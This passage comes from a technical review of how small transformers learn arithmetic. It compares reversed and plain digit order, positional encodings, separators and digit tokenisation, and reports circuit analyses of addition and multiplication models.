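Lee and colleagues counted the examples a model needs, while Zhao and colleagues counted training steps on a large data set, so their results do not strictly contradict each other. Bachmann and Nagarajan's addition experiment has features of both studies and helps narrow down the cause.

| | Lee and colleagues | Bachmann and Nagarajan | Zhao and colleagues |
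|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 6 layers | 12 layers | 6 layers |
| Numbers in each sum | Two | Two | Four |
| Sampling | Balanced by length and carries | Random | Uniform |
| Training data | Up to 10,000 sums in the main comparison | Repeated draws from all sums outside the test set | 1 million sums |
| Layout | Dollar signs in the reversed format only | Leading zeros | Same layout in both formats |
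| Measure of speed | Examples | Training steps | Training steps |
| Faster format | Reversed | Reversed | Plain |

Bachmann and Nagarajan trained models on plentiful random data, and the reversed format still took fewer training steps to learn. Scarce data, balanced sampling and the dollar signs are therefore less likely to explain the disagreement, though any of them could change the size of the gap.

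The number of operands is a more likely cause. With two numbers, the units digit of the answer depends on two digits, which have 100 possible combinations. With four numbers there are 10,000 combinations, and knowing only three of the four digits does not help predict the units digit of the answer. The reversed format puts the units digit first, where the model has no earlier answer digits to use. Zhao and colleagues also trained models on sums of two numbers in both formats, but they discuss only the order of learning in those runs, so the effect of the number of operands on speed remains unclear. The experiments also differ in model depth and learning rate.

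Decoding probably doesn't explain the order of learning. Zhao and colleagues normally sampled digits at a temperature of 0.8, which sometimes selects a less probable digit, but they found the same order when they always chose the most probable digit.

Sampling might affect the order in which the model learns the digits more than how fast it learns them. The 10,000 sums that Lee and colleagues used include every one-digit sum, so the model can learn the units without any other columns. A million sums of four uniformly sampled numbers will almost certainly include none with only one-digit numbers. Balancing the carries also makes the digits less uniform, which could create correlations that random sums lack. Zhao and colleagues used uniform operands in all their addition training, so the order of learning on balanced data is untested.

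### Whether reversal produces the school method

Reversal reduces the number of training examples needed when small models are trained from scratch to add two numbers. Digit-by-digit error rates contradict the claim that it also makes a model learn the units first. Whether a model trained on reversed sums ends up using the school method is a separate question that needs its own evidence, because the order in which a model learns the digits does not show which method it uses at the end.

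Some of NanoGPT's behaviour does resemble the school method. When Lee and colleagues put random wrong digits in the first two places of a reversed answer, the next digit NanoGPT wrote was exactly right in 81.26 per cent of cases and otherwise off by 1, counting 9 and 0 as neighbours. A model that added the column correctly but sometimes got the carry wrong would make the same errors. If NanoGPT had ignored the digits already written, its accuracy would have stayed at almost 100 per cent, so it must have used them, probably to work out the carry.

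Other results suggest that the model had not learned a general procedure. The school method treats a 5 in the units like a 5 in any other column, but accuracy fell to 66 per cent when numbers with a 5 in the units were left out of training. A model trained on reversed sums of one- and three-digit numbers could not add two-digit numbers. Writing out the steps does not guarantee that a model uses the school method either. When the researchers filled the simplified scratchpad with random digits and carries but kept the final answers correct, NanoGPT still reached full accuracy, though it needed more examples.

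Zhao and colleagues found a smaller weakness in a reversed-format model trained on sums of two numbers. It got 99.99 per cent of sums right when every column produced a carry, but 98.03 per cent when the total was within 2 of a multiple of 1,000. In sums such as 890 + 109 = 999, the digits in each column add up to 9, so a single carry from the units would change every digit of the answer. Someone who used the school method without mistakes would get both kinds of sum right. To find out which method a model uses, researchers have to analyse its circuits.

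### Errors in comparing and sorting

A model that learns several parts of a task at once can combine them wrongly. Zhao and colleagues trained NanoGPT to compare two four-digit numbers and answer with >, < or =. In a fifth of the training pairs, the two numbers were equal. The model soon learned to compare the thousands digits, but after about 200 steps it became worse at pairs such as 9157 and 1157, which differ only in that digit. It was learning to answer "=" at the time, and apparently gave that answer when only three digits matched. It recovered later in training.

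Some errors persisted when the model had to sort four numbers of three or four digits into ascending order. Its final error rate on ordinary test lists was 1.7 per cent, but in some lists it blended two of the numbers. For example, given 1000, 6589, 6682 and 9999, a model making this error could replace the middle two with 6582 and 6689. The output would still be in ascending order, so checking the order alone would not catch the mistake.

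Blending occurred in 6.63 per cent of lists like this one, where the second and last digits of the middle numbers rank them in opposite orders, and in 3.61 per cent of lists where both digits rank them the same way. Blending stopped when the researchers changed one number so that the two no longer shared a third digit. Perhaps the model uses the last digit it wrote to find its place in the input, and loses its place when both numbers have that digit in the same position.

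Tests that resemble the training data can miss large failures. A model trained on uniformly random numbers from 0 to 9999 sorted similar lists perfectly, but scored below 10 per cent on lists with one number of each length, such as 15, 4, 5303 and 920. Such lists are rare in uniform data because about nine in ten of the numbers have four digits. The sorting experiments did not vary the digit order, so it is unclear whether another order would prevent these errors.

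### Searching for an order automatically

The structure of addition suggests a digit order, but other tasks may not offer an obvious one. *Training LLMs Beyond Next Token Prediction* (2025) tests a rule that starts with the answer digits that have the highest mutual information with the question. Three digits have only six possible orders, so the researchers trained GPT-type models on all six to find the best and compare the rule with every alternative. Such a search is impractical for 13 tokens, which have more than six billion possible orders.

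Sato, Kawamoto and Kera (2025), in *Discovering Learning-Friendly Generation Orders for Sequential Computation*, use a short training run to choose an output order. Their method trains a small GPT-2 model for one or two passes over data in which the same answers appear in many different orders. It then ranks the orders by the model's loss on held-out examples, assuming that the loss falls sooner for orders that are easier to learn. To test more orders, it rearranges large blocks within the best ones, then the tokens inside each block, and ranks the results again.

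The method was tested on tasks in which each output depends on the one before it, such as yᵢ = max(xᵢ + yᵢ₋₁, 0). With 20 outputs, a GPT-2 model trained on the natural order, from first to last, got 99.6 per cent of sequences entirely right, while one trained on the reverse order got 5.6 per cent. For sequences of 13 outputs, the search found the natural order from a random start.

The method also rediscovered reversed digits for multiplication. Shen and colleagues had shown in 2023 that GPT-2 Small learned to multiply numbers of up to five digits much better when it wrote the product in reverse. Sato and colleagues found this order from a random start for products of up to 10 digits, and it raised the success rate from 72.9 to 100 per cent. The search took a little over three hours, less than half as long as the final training run. For products of up to 20 digits, the reversed order raised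 success from 9.7 to 98.2 per cent, but the search found it only when the initial candidates had some structure, and from a random start it failed at 12 digits.

Another of their experiments shows that knowing which values depend on which is not always enough to choose an order. They simulated systems of several variables that affect one another after a delay, and compared four orders in which every value came after the values it depended on. In a system based on modular arithmetic, two of these orders gave 100 per cent success and the other two gave none. Using the short training run to choose an order worked in five of the six systems. In the sixth, the early losses were almost tied, and the chosen order had a success rate of 1.4 per cent, although another reached 64.5 per cent. When the leading orders have such similar losses, it is safer to give each a full training run before choosing.

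## Choosing position encodings, separators and digit grouping

In the reversed format, each answer digit depends on one column and a carry, but the model still has to find that column in the input. In *Transformers Can Achieve Length Generalization But Not Robustly*, Zhou, Alon and colleagues (2024) split addition into finding the right digits and adding them to the carry. Adding is easy to learn because there are only 200 cases (100 pairs of digits, each with or without a carry). Finding the digits is harder because their positions change with the length of the numbers.

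### Why one more digit can break a model

Suppose a model reads and writes every number in reverse, so that 128 + 367 = 495 becomes 821+763=594. It predicts the 5 at the equals sign. From there, the 7 is three places back and the 8 is seven places back, and the distances are the same for the other two columns. For two n-digit numbers, the model needs the digits n and 2n + 1 places back.

With four-digit numbers, the distances become 4 and 9. A model that has learned only to look back 3 and 7 places will start by adding the tens digit of the second number to the hundreds digit of the first. Zhou and colleagues saw similar errors in models trained on sums of up to 10 digits. On 11-digit sums, the models often added the digits next to the correct ones instead.

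An absolute positional encoding, which gives each place in the text its own vector, also makes longer sums harder, because they use places that never occurred in training. In *Arithmetic OOD Failure Unfolds in Stages in Minimal GPTs*, Shintani (2026) trained a one-layer transformer on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, written like 49+07=056. The model got 92 per cent of such sums right. When Shintani wrote the same sums with an extra zero in front of each number, as in 049+007=0056, accuracy fell to 0.08 per cent.

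Adding the longer layout to the training data raised accuracy on it to 44 per cent but lowered accuracy on the original layout to 59 per cent. The model still got almost no genuine three-digit sums right. The hundreds digit of its training answers had always been 0 or 1, and the model apparently treated it as a marker for a carry.

### Remedies from 2023 and 2024

One remedy is to leave out the positional encoding. Causal attention lets each token draw only on earlier ones, so a network with several layers can still work out the order of the tokens. *Universal Length Generalization with Turing Programs* (2024) reports that earlier work with this method generalized from 8 digits in training to 9 in testing. In *Position Coupling*, Cho, Cha and colleagues (2024) trained a six-layer model without positional encoding on sums of 1 to 30 digits. It got 99.22 per cent of 34-digit sums right but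 failed on much longer ones. They also proved that a one-layer model without positional encoding can get at most 6.2 per cent of three-digit sums right. At the equals sign, such a model cannot distinguish 128+367 from 821+763, because both contain the same characters.

Randomised positions expose the model to higher position numbers during training. The simplest version starts each example's numbering at a random point. A model that Cho and colleagues trained this way on the same sums reached 98.26 per cent at 34 digits. Random starting points train all the position vectors but leave the distances between digits unchanged, which may be why they helped so little. Another version draws an increasing sequence of position numbers, with gaps, from a range longer than any test input. A related method puts spaces at random between the digits, but in earlier work it extended the length models could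 handle only from 10 digits to 11.

Index hints are letters placed before each digit to mark its position. In an example from Zhou and colleagues, 42+39=81 becomes a4b2+a3b9=a8b1. To find the digits for column b, the model can search for the earlier b's and read the character after each one, however far back it is. During training, the letters start at a random point in a fixed list, so the model also learns the letters that only longer sums need.

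In earlier work, index hints let models generalize from 30 digits to 45. In Cho and colleagues' implementation, a model with hints and no positional encoding reached 95.19 per cent accuracy at 45 digits, but models with hints failed completely at 70 digits and above. Hints also double the length of the text, which can quadruple the time and memory needed for training. The model also has to write the hint letters as well as the digits.

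Zhou and colleagues combined index hints, reversed digits and randomised positions with FIRE, a positional encoding that adds a learned bias to the attention score between positions i and j:

b(i, j) = f( ψ(i − j) / ψ(max(L, i)) ), where ψ(x) = log(cx + 1)

Here i is the position that draws information, j is the earlier position it draws from, f is a small neural network, and c and L are learned numbers. The ratio always lies between 0 and 1, so a longer sum does not give f an input outside that range. A model with 25 million parameters, trained on sums of 1 to 40 digits, got more than 98 per cent of 100-digit sums right in the best of ten runs. Without the hints, models with FIRE did badly even on 40-digit sums, which were within the training range.

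Position coupling changes the position numbers instead of the text. Cho and colleagues give digits with the same place value the same number. Their example is 653 + 49 = 702, padded with zeros and with the answer reversed:

| Token | 6 | 5 | 3 | + | 0 | 4 | 9 | = | 2 | 0 | 7 | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position number | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 8 | 7 | 6 | 5 |

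The digits the model must add next always have a position number one lower than the current token's. At the equals sign, numbered 9, the model adds the two digits numbered 8. This rule holds for every column and every length of sum. The starting number is random in training, so the model learns all the position numbers that long sums require.

After training on sums of 1 to 30 digits, one-layer models got 95.65 per cent of 200-digit sums right and three-layer models got 98 per cent. Training on sums of 1 to 10 digits was enough for 95 per cent accuracy on 70-digit sums. However, Cho and colleagues used 200-digit validation sums to choose which checkpoint of each one-layer model to evaluate, so long sums influenced the one-layer results.

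A one-layer, two-head transformer with coupled positions can provably add numbers of up to 2^⌊(d − 17)/2⌋ − 2 digits, where d is the size of its internal vectors. For d = 64, that is more than eight million digits.

McLeish, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Can Do Arithmetic with the Right Embeddings*, developed a similar method called Abacus embeddings, which numbers each digit by its place within its own number. They reversed the operands and the answer, so the count begins at the units digit. In training, it starts from a random value between 1 and 100. After training on numbers of up to 20 digits, standard models with Abacus embeddings averaged 92.9 per cent accuracy on longer sums of up to 100 digits. Models that also fed the input back in and ran the same block of layers more than once averaged 99.1 per cent. The models could handle sums of up to 120 digits, which is about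 as far as the position numbers used in training extend.

| Method | Digits in training | Digits in testing | Accuracy | Runs behind the figure | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No positional encoding | 1–30 | 34 | 99.22% | Median of 8 | Cho and colleagues |
| Random starting position | 1–30 | 34 | 98.26% | Median of 8 | Cho and colleagues |
| Index hints, no positional encoding | 1–30 | 45 | 95.19% | Median of 8 | Cho and colleagues |
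| FIRE, randomised positions and index hints | 1–40 | 100 | Over 98% | Best of 10 | Zhou and colleagues |
| Position coupling, three layers | 1–30 | 200 | 98.00% | Median of 8 | Cho and colleagues |
| Abacus embeddings, reused block of layers | Up to 20 | Up to 100 | 99.1% | Mean of 3 | McLeish and colleagues |

The number of runs matters because results on long sums vary widely between random seeds. In Zhou and colleagues' experiments, runs that differed only in their initial weights all added numbers of the training lengths perfectly, but on longer sums the best was nearly perfect at 100 digits and the worst scored zero at 90. Changing the order of the training data also made a large difference. Six-layer models with position coupling varied too, with a median accuracy of only 68.3 per cent at 200 digits, although the best runs were nearly perfect. Validation on the training lengths cannot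 identify the good runs, so anyone using these methods should train several models and test each on long sums.

Every result in the table used reversed answers, but some methods depend on reversal more than others. FIRE with the plain format worked up to about 60 digits. For one-layer models with position coupling, accuracy at 200 digits fell from 97.7 to 5.6 per cent without reversal, and to zero without zero-padding. Six-layer models depended less on reversal and padding, and their best median accuracy, 94.5 per cent, came from reversed answers without padding. A layout that suits a small model may therefore be a poor choice for a larger one.

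### What newer work has changed

In *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test*, Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson (2026) trained small transformers on a range of tasks and found that different tasks needed different positional encodings for length generalisation. They add that current theory does not predict which encoding a task needs.

Nevermann and Gros (2026), in *Distance generalization in transformers*, tested unfamiliar distances without making the text longer. They trained eight-layer transformers to copy ten tokens after a delay of 15 to 25 tokens, then changed the delay. Models without positional encoding did best. RoPE, the most common choice in large language models, did worst. It rotates the model's internal vectors by an angle that depends on position. In Zhou and colleagues' addition experiments, FIRE did better than no encoding. The two results are compatible because Nevermann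 and Gros did not test FIRE.

The review *Numeracy in Large Language Models* (2026) warns against ALiBi, an encoding that reduces attention in proportion to distance, because carries can come from far away. In the reversed format, however, the carry comes from the previous column, so the penalty is more likely to interfere with finding the operand digits, which get further away as the numbers grow.

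One recent experiment suggests that models with RoPE can align digits exactly. In *Don't Train It, Write It* (2026), an AI agent wrote an addition procedure directly into the weights of Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, which use RoPE. The procedure measures the length of the numbers, then uses it to fetch the two digits for the current column. The agent could run the models only on sums of up to 12 digits, but in all ten sessions the finished model was right on every test sum of up to 30 digits. A model fine-tuned on the same practice material lost accuracy as the numbers grew, so ordinary training did not produce the weights for exact alignment, even though such weights exist.

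These models can still fail when five to eight neighbouring columns, depending on the session, each add up to 9. The chance that five given columns in a random sum all add up to 9 is 1 in 100,000, so the 3,000 test sums in a session would usually contain no such case.

Assigning positions by role also works outside addition. *Universal Transformers for Circuit Computations* (Ito, Puri and colleagues, 2026) introduces a positional encoding that counts how deeply each part of an expression is nested in brackets. The transformer applies the same layer repeatedly and solves the innermost brackets each time. After training on expressions nested one or two levels deep, it made no errors on longer ones in Boolean logic, modular arithmetic and operations on lists. The method requires fully bracketed expressions and was not tested on multi-digit addition.

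Large models now add much longer numbers than these small models do. *Sketchpad* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol got 217 of 220 problems right in a test with sums of 10 to 1,000 digits and products of numbers with 2 to 20 digits. Its three errors were on sums of 300 and 1,000 digits, and those answers looked no different from the correct ones.

### Separators as a place to hold the carry

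A separator can also change what a model computes when the numbers have a fixed length. Satariyan, Cousin and Biau (2026), in *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable*, trained six-layer transformers to multiply two four-digit numbers in the plain format, without written steps. Three runs with a space between all the digits got 89, 80 and 78 per cent of products exactly right, compared with 1 per cent for a run without spaces. Differences between seeds are unlikely to explain the gap, although there was only one run without spaces.

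The spaces may give the model a separate position for computing the next digit. In the compact format, the model has to represent the digit it has just written and predict the next one at the same position. With spaces, it predicts each digit at the preceding space, which has no digit value of its own. In multiplication, where the carry can be as large as 30, different carries appear as different points on a ring in the model's activations at the space.

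To test whether the model uses this signal, the researchers took pairs of problems in which a column had the same sum before the carry but a different incoming carry. They replaced the activations at one space in the first problem with those from the second. For the thousands digit, this made the model give the digit that the second problem's carry would produce in up to 84 per cent of cases, even when they replaced the activations before the last layer. For some other middle columns, the carry first appeared at the neighbouring space and then moved to the column's own space.

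The experiment does not establish why the spaces help, because they also add positions where the model can compute and may make the columns easier to line up. The researchers have not yet compared spaces in the answer alone with spaces in the question alone, or tried another separator.

### A two-dimensional layout

In *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication*, Wei (2026) argues that the dependency between distant digits in multiplication comes from writing the numbers in a line and processing them with a fixed number of layers, and that a different layout can remove it. Wei rejects the usual explanation that multiplication is hard because carries link distant digits.

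Wei's layout for two n-bit binary numbers is a grid in which the cell in row i and column j starts with the product aᵢ × bⱼ. At each step:

1. Every value outside the first column moves one cell down and one to the left, so products with the same place value end up in the same row of the first column.
2. Each cell in the first column keeps its remainder after division by 2 and passes the carry to the cell below.

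Each cell's new value therefore depends only on its neighbours. Wei trained a 321-parameter network to predict single steps on numbers of 2 to 6 bits, then applied it repeatedly to longer numbers. It made no errors at any tested length up to 4,096 bits. Wei tested 50 pairs of numbers at each of the longer lengths.

The result supports the claim that a local rule is enough, but the layout does much of the computation before the network starts. The grid already contains every digit product, and an extra input marks each value as odd or even. The grid also grows with the square of the length, to more than 33 million cells for 4,096 bits. When Wei gave the same grid to transformers, they learned the single steps perfectly but failed when they had to repeat them on larger grids. A two-dimensional layout therefore helps only if the network can also apply a local rule reliably many times.

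Two-dimensional position numbers can help transformers on other tasks. Cho and colleagues gave each cell of a Minesweeper board one number for its row and one for its column, and trained a model to count the mines around each cell. After training on boards with sides of 5 to 9 cells, the model was right on 98 per cent of 12-by-12 boards. A model without positional encoding did badly even on the training sizes.

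### One digit or three in each token

A tokeniser, which divides text into tokens, may group the digits before any other formatting choice takes effect. According to *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (2026), Qwen models and early versions of Llama use one token per digit, while OpenAI's recent open-weight models and newer versions of Llama have a token for every number of one to three digits.

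With three-digit tokens, an answer takes about a third as many steps, but the model has to compute three digits in each one. There are a million possible pairs of three-digit groups, compared with 100 pairs of single digits. Carries seldom pass through a whole group, though, because that happens only when two groups add up to 999. This is true of one pair in 1,000, whereas one pair of single digits in ten adds up to 9.

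Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2026), in *When Tokenization is Secretly Output Supervision*, separated the effects of input and output tokens. They trained four-layer transformers to add three-digit numbers in the reversed format, with either one token per digit or one token per number on each side. The five best checkpoints of each type had the following average accuracy:

| | One token per digit in the answer | One token for the whole answer |
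|---|---|---|
| One token per digit in the question | 100% | 98.9% |
| One token per number in the question | 98.6% | 85.3% |

One paper concludes that the output tokens determine how hard the task is, because a model that writes separate digits gets a training signal for each one, while a model that writes the number as a single token gets no credit for two correct digits out of three. The training curves support this conclusion, since models that wrote digits learned much more reliably whether they read separate digits or whole numbers. But the input matters too. Among models that wrote the answer as one token, those that read separate digits scored almost 14 points higher in accuracy.

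Differences in tokenisation complicate comparisons between models, because two models may have learned different tasks from the same sums. Baeumel and colleagues surveyed 120 papers on numerical reasoning from 2024 and 2025. Only about 10 per cent reported how the models tokenised numbers, and 69 per cent compared models with different schemes without mentioning the difference.

### Grouping from the left or the right

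Three-digit tokens also raise the question of where to start grouping. Singh and Strouse (2024), in *Tokenization counts*, illustrate the difference with 8302080 + 3529456 = 11831536:

| | First number | Second number | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the left | 830 208 0 | 352 945 6 | 118 315 36 |
| From the right | 8 302 080 | 3 529 456 | 11 831 536 |

Grouping from the right gives each token a fixed place value, so the model can add the groups as if they were columns. With grouping from the left, a token's place value depends on the length of the number. In this sum, the answer has one more digit than the operands, so its groups don't line up with the operands' groups. To write 315, the model needs the last digit of each operand's first token and the first two digits of each operand's second token.

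GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 grouped digits from the left. Singh and Strouse added commas to force grouping from the right, as in 8,302,080. On sums of numbers with 7 to 9 digits, this raised the accuracy of the March 2023 version of GPT-3.5 from 75.6 to 97.8 per cent, and that of GPT-4 from 84.4 to 98.9 per cent. Other separators, such as spaces or hash signs, worked about as well in GPT-3.5. Separators that kept the grouping from the left did not help, which rules out the extra tokens as the cause. GPT-3.5 also improved when it rewrote the problem with commas before solving it.

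With grouping from the left, GPT-3.5 was right only 8.25 per cent of the time when the answer was longer than both operands. It nearly always got the first three digits right and the fourth wrong. The fourth digit begins the second answer token, where the groups no longer match. Most of the remaining errors, with either grouping, were off by one in the last digit of a token, where a carry from the next token would arrive.

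These results are from old models, but grouping still affects newer ones. *AI-rithmetic* (Bie, Dick and colleagues, 2026) tested several models from 2024 and 2025 on sums of two equally long numbers, with 100 problems for each length from 1 to 100 digits. GPT-5, which groups digits from the left, was more accurate when the length was a multiple of three, so that every operand token was full. Most of its errors were consistent with shifting one number relative to the other. In Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-4o, which also appear to use three-digit tokens, such shifts were most often three places. In the Gemini 2.5 models, which appear to use one token per digit, they were usually one place.

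However, models that used single-digit tokens made more misalignment errors overall. Longer tokens may help by leaving fewer items to line up, as long as the groups match.

Developers have not settled on one scheme. The *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) cites Singh and Strouse as the reason for grouping digits from the right. Token counts in *Watermark Claims Under Test* (2026) suggest that Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Fable 5.1 group in threes from the left, although the counts are estimates and do not show the boundaries directly. The best grouping also depends on what the digits mean. *TokSuite* (2025) notes that grouping by thousands suits mathematics better than dates. It would split the date 20240315 into 20 240 315, dividing the year between two tokens.

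## Reading the learned algorithm out of small arithmetic models

Researchers read or change a model's internal activations to find out which method it learned. Arithmetic suits this work because every correct intermediate value is known, and retraining a small transformer with a different format or number of layers takes little compute.

### Ablation and patching

Ablation removes part of a network's computation, usually by replacing that part's output with zero or with its average over many inputs. If the model then fails on sums with a carry but still gets the others right, the missing part probably helped with carrying. However, the rest of the network may never have received such a replacement value in training, so the replacement itself may cause some of the errors. And if several parts do the same job, removing one may change nothing.

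Activation patching replaces an activation with one from a different input. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) describes a patching test for pretrained models that uses the sums 347 + 231 = 578, which has no carries, and 347 + 415 = 762, in which the units carry. The researchers copy the activations that handle the units from the second sum into the first. The answer should become 572 if these activations contain only the units digit, and 582 if they also pass on the carry.

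The two inputs should, as far as possible, differ only in the quantity under test. When Satariyan and colleagues patched carries between problems matched in this way, their multiplication model gave the expected digit for one column in 85 to 95 per cent of cases, compared with about 10 per cent when they patched in an average over unmatched problems. Even a matched patch cannot show whether an activation holds the carry or the column's total including the carry, because both would lead to the same digit.

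### Why a readable quantity may be unused

In Darade and Thorat's digit-extraction experiment, described earlier, probes at the token for D explained 96 per cent of the variance in the quotient N/B^D, but the answer positions did not take the quotient from that token.

The researchers then ran the same probes on networks with random initial weights. Much of the information was already readable, and training closed at most a third of the remaining gap for the quotient. A linear formula in N, B and D explained only 50 per cent of the variance. The quotient was therefore readable largely because of how an untrained network transforms its inputs, not because the model had learned to calculate it.

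They also used ablation to test when the answer positions needed the D token. Accuracy stayed at 91 per cent when they stopped the answer positions from reading that token in the upper eight of the ten layers, but fell to 35 per cent when they blocked the second layer as well. Only the patching experiment ruled out the quotient. The ablation did not, because the quotient was already readable in the early layers.

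Finally, Darade and Thorat searched for a smaller set of attention connections that could do the task. A set with 28 per cent of the possible connections between positions still gave 93.4 per cent accuracy. In this circuit, information about N, B and D stayed mostly separate until it reached the answer positions. They did not work out how those positions combine the three inputs, so the model may still calculate a quotient there.

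### A one-layer model with a lookahead of two columns

In *Understanding Addition In Transformers*, Quirke and Barez (2023) analysed a one-layer transformer that adds two five-digit numbers in the plain format. The model has three attention heads, which move information between positions.

They ablated the model's internal state at each position in turn. Nothing it had computed before the equals sign affected its answers. It worked out each answer digit in a single step, at the position just before that digit. For the thousands digit, the three heads divide the work as follows:

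- One adds the two thousands digits and ignores any carry.
- One determines whether the hundreds digits add up to 10 or more, to exactly 9, or to less.
- One determines whether the tens digits add up to 10 or more.

The feed-forward layer, which processes each position separately, turns these results into a digit. Quirke and Barez suggest that the layer has memorised the answer for each of the 10 × 3 × 2 = 60 possible combinations, but they did not test this. Ablation does support the roles of the heads. On sums without carries, ablating the head that adds the current column raised the loss from 0.05 to 3.7, while ablating either of the others raised it only to 0.08.

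The model therefore has a lookahead of two columns. It can add 45 + 55 = 100, where the carry from the units crosses one column, but it is unreliable on 445 + 555 = 1000, where the carry crosses two. In the second sum, the hundreds digits add up to 9 and so do the tens digits, so the thousands digit depends on the units, which the rule does not use. A model that followed the rule exactly would get only the thousands digit wrong, writing 000000 instead of 001000.

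Quirke and Barez predicted this failure from their analysis and then confirmed it. The failure occurred even though they had made such sums more common in the training data. A second one-layer model, with a different random seed, a different optimiser and a plus sign before the answer, had the same weakness.

### Exact addition in the plain format

Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024), in *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers*, trained another one-layer model of this kind, which made 12,621 errors in a million five-digit sums, or 1.26 per cent. This is close to what the two-column rule predicts, because a carry crosses at least two neighbouring columns in about 1.35 per cent of uniformly random five-digit sums. A lookahead of one column would fail on about 17 per cent of such sums. The comparison is approximate, because the two leading digits use a variant of the method that Quirke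 and Barez did not work out, and the million test sums may not have been uniformly random.

Several changes to the one-layer model failed to fix the problem. More examples with long carry chains sped up training but did not reduce the final loss. Extra attention heads did not help, nor did replacing the equals sign with the word "equals", which gave the model more positions to compute in before the first answer digit. The smallest model that did much better had two layers with three heads each.

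Even with two or three layers, early models failed on long chains, so the researchers adjusted 60 per cent of the training data to include more hard cases. For addition, they changed some digits of one number so that their columns added up to 9. They trained 46 models on addition, subtraction or both, with numbers of 5 to 15 digits, and 29 of them made fewer than ten errors in a million problems. These 29 included 13 of the 16 addition models, but none that handled more than 13 digits. The 14-digit addition model made 199 errors in a million.

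From these models, the researchers derived an exact algorithm for adding from left to right. It performs the search described earlier, for the nearest column whose digits do not sum to 9. Each column gets the value 1 if it creates a carry, 0 if it stops one and U, for uncertain, if it passes one on. This rule combines neighbouring values:

T(x, y) = y if x = U, and x otherwise

In 555 + 448 = 1003, the hundreds and tens are both U and the units are 1. T(U, U) is U, and T(U, 1) is 1, so a carry reaches the thousands and the answer begins with 1. The units column is never uncertain, because no carry enters it. A program that followed the algorithm made no errors in a million sums.

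Part of the evidence that the models use this method comes from causal tests on four of them. When a patch changed only the carry that decided a digit, that digit changed and no others did. Control patches that left the carry the same had no such effect. In a five-digit model, Quirke and colleagues kept the 48 of 152 components they had identified and replaced the rest with averages. The model kept 94 per cent of its accuracy, but it kept none when they preserved 48 random components instead. All 27 accurate models that could add contained the same basic circuit, though different heads implemented it in different models. The tests did not identify a head that selects the deciding column.

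The study also shows how ablation can miss important components. In a six-digit model trained on both operations, keeping only the components that ablation had identified preserved about half the accuracy on subtractions with positive answers and 37 per cent on those with negative answers. Restoring about ten more heads raised both figures to at least 94 per cent. These heads carried the same information about borrowing, so removing any one of them had made almost no difference.

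In subtraction, the models write the sign first, as in 325 − 329 = −004. The sign can depend on every digit of both numbers, and it determines whether each column needs the first digit minus the second or the reverse. The models compute both differences, then choose between them using the sign they have already written. Subtraction was harder to learn, and only two of the seven models trained solely on it met the accuracy threshold.

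These results show that the plain format makes addition harder but not impossible. The model failed on long carry chains because it had too few layers and such chains were rare in its training data. Correcting both problems removed nearly all the errors on numbers of up to 13 digits.

### Separate parts for finding and adding carries

In *Carrying over Algorithm in Transformers*, Kruthoff (2024) studied two-layer models that add numbers of up to three digits with sums below 1,000. In most of them, attention runs in both directions and the model produces all three answer digits at once rather than one after another. The first layer adds the digits in each column and separates column totals of 10 or more from smaller ones. In the second layer, one attention head helps determine which columns receive a carry, and the feed-forward network adds the carried 1.

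Ablation separated the two jobs. Without the last feed-forward layer, the models still got 90 to 96 per cent of the digits right in sums with no carries. Where a digit needed a carry, they were right at most 14 per cent of the time, and nearly all the wrong digits were exactly 1 too low. Without the deciding head, they added every carry that was needed but also many that were not.

Kruthoff found much the same circuit in an autoregressive model that wrote its answers in the plain format, so writing the digits one after another did not produce a fundamentally different method at this length. But the circuit did not extend to longer numbers by itself. Models trained only on three-digit sums got 10 to 15 per cent of six-digit sums right, and adding just 100 six-digit examples to the training data made them nearly perfect.

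### Multiplication with reversed digits

Reversal helps less with multiplication. If aᵢ and bⱼ are the digits of the two numbers, counted from the units, and rₖ₋₁ is the carry into column k, the column's total tₖ is:

tₖ = Σ aᵢbⱼ + rₖ₋₁, summed over all pairs with i + j = k

The answer digit is tₖ mod 10 and the next carry is ⌊tₖ / 10⌋. Unlike in the addition of two numbers, the last digit written does not reveal the carry, because it is only the previous column's total mod 10. The model has to keep track of the carry or recompute it from the lower columns.

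In *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025) trained two-layer transformers to multiply two four-digit numbers, with both numbers and the product written in the reversed format. A model trained only on questions and answers got less than 1 per cent of products right, although about 81 per cent of its individual digits were correct. It learned the three lowest digits and the highest one but never the four in between, and a 12-layer model did no better.

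The same two-layer design reached 100 per cent accuracy when its training examples initially included written working, with partial products and running totals. The researchers removed eight tokens of this working after each pass through the data, until only the question and answer were left. The finished model had learned to do the work internally, without writing any steps.

Its attention patterns suggest that heads in the first layer read pairs of digits from the two numbers and store information about their products at earlier positions, and that each answer position in the second layer collects the products needed for its digit. For the third answer digit, these are a₂b₀, a₁b₁ and a₀b₂, along with the products that determine the carry.

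Bai and colleagues changed one digit of the question at a time and measured the effect on the model's score for each answer digit. The successful model depended on the right digits, while the failed one missed some of the dependencies for the middle of the answer. A probe could also read tₖ much more accurately from the successful model. The researchers did not patch the stored products, so there is less evidence for this mechanism than for the carry circuit of Quirke and colleagues.

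A further training experiment supports their explanation of the failure. They trained a new two-layer model to predict the answer digits and also to predict tₖ from two of its attention heads. It reached 99 per cent accuracy without seeing written steps, so gradually removing the steps is not the only way to teach the missing dependencies. The larger model of Satariyan and colleagues, which was trained on about twelve times as many examples and with spaces between the digits, also succeeded without written steps.

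### What is known about circuits for reversed addition

The closest account of a circuit for reversed addition comes from a one-layer model with position coupling. Cho and colleagues trained it on sums of up to five digits. One of the model's two attention patterns covers the two digits it has to add next, and the other covers the previous column, including the answer digit already written there.

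These patterns fit the method described earlier, in which the model infers the carry from the last digit written, and they resemble those in a transformer the researchers built by hand. But the researchers did not ablate or patch the trained model, so the patterns show only which digits it attends to, not how it uses them. *From Interpolation to Extrapolation* (2023) also examines attention in a model that writes the lowest digit first, and finds that the model attends to the right digits only for numbers no longer than those in training.

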